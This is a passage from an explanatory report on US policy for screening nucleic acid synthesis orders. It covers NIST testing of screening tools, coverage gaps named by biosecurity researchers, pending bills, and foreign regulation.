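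ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* shows that an earlier framework had already tied research funding to buying from suppliers that screen, although some accounts say the new framework made a voluntary practice compulsory. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace the earlier framework. The larger change is in enforcement. The old framework relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, while the new one has NIST test the screening tools.

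The policy's effect on redesigned proteins will depend on which sequences NIST includes in its tests. All four tools in the fragment study, including the weaker ones, would probably pass a test made up only of natural sequences. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to authorise tests that include AI-designed sequences.

Biosecurity researchers broadly welcomed the policy but pointed to gaps, according to a *Science* report relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder but objected that it exempts very short sequences and covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it does not apply to the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can modify existing DNA without ordering a whole gene. Drew Endy of Stanford University called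 verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time.

A private company or individual can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Suppliers with federally funded customers may screen all customers, but those with only private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. Major American manufacturers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, partly because firms that skip screening can undercut them. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in June, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

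Stricter rules can hinder research. Schoeder warned that slow approvals could hold up legitimate work such as vaccine development, which often uses viral sequences. A screen that flags harmless genes because of the organism they come from would make those delays more frequent.

The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have put forward guidance or legislation of their own. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, these efforts and the American ones still centre on comparing orders with sequences from listed pathogens. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. That incentive is weaker for suppliers with no American customers.
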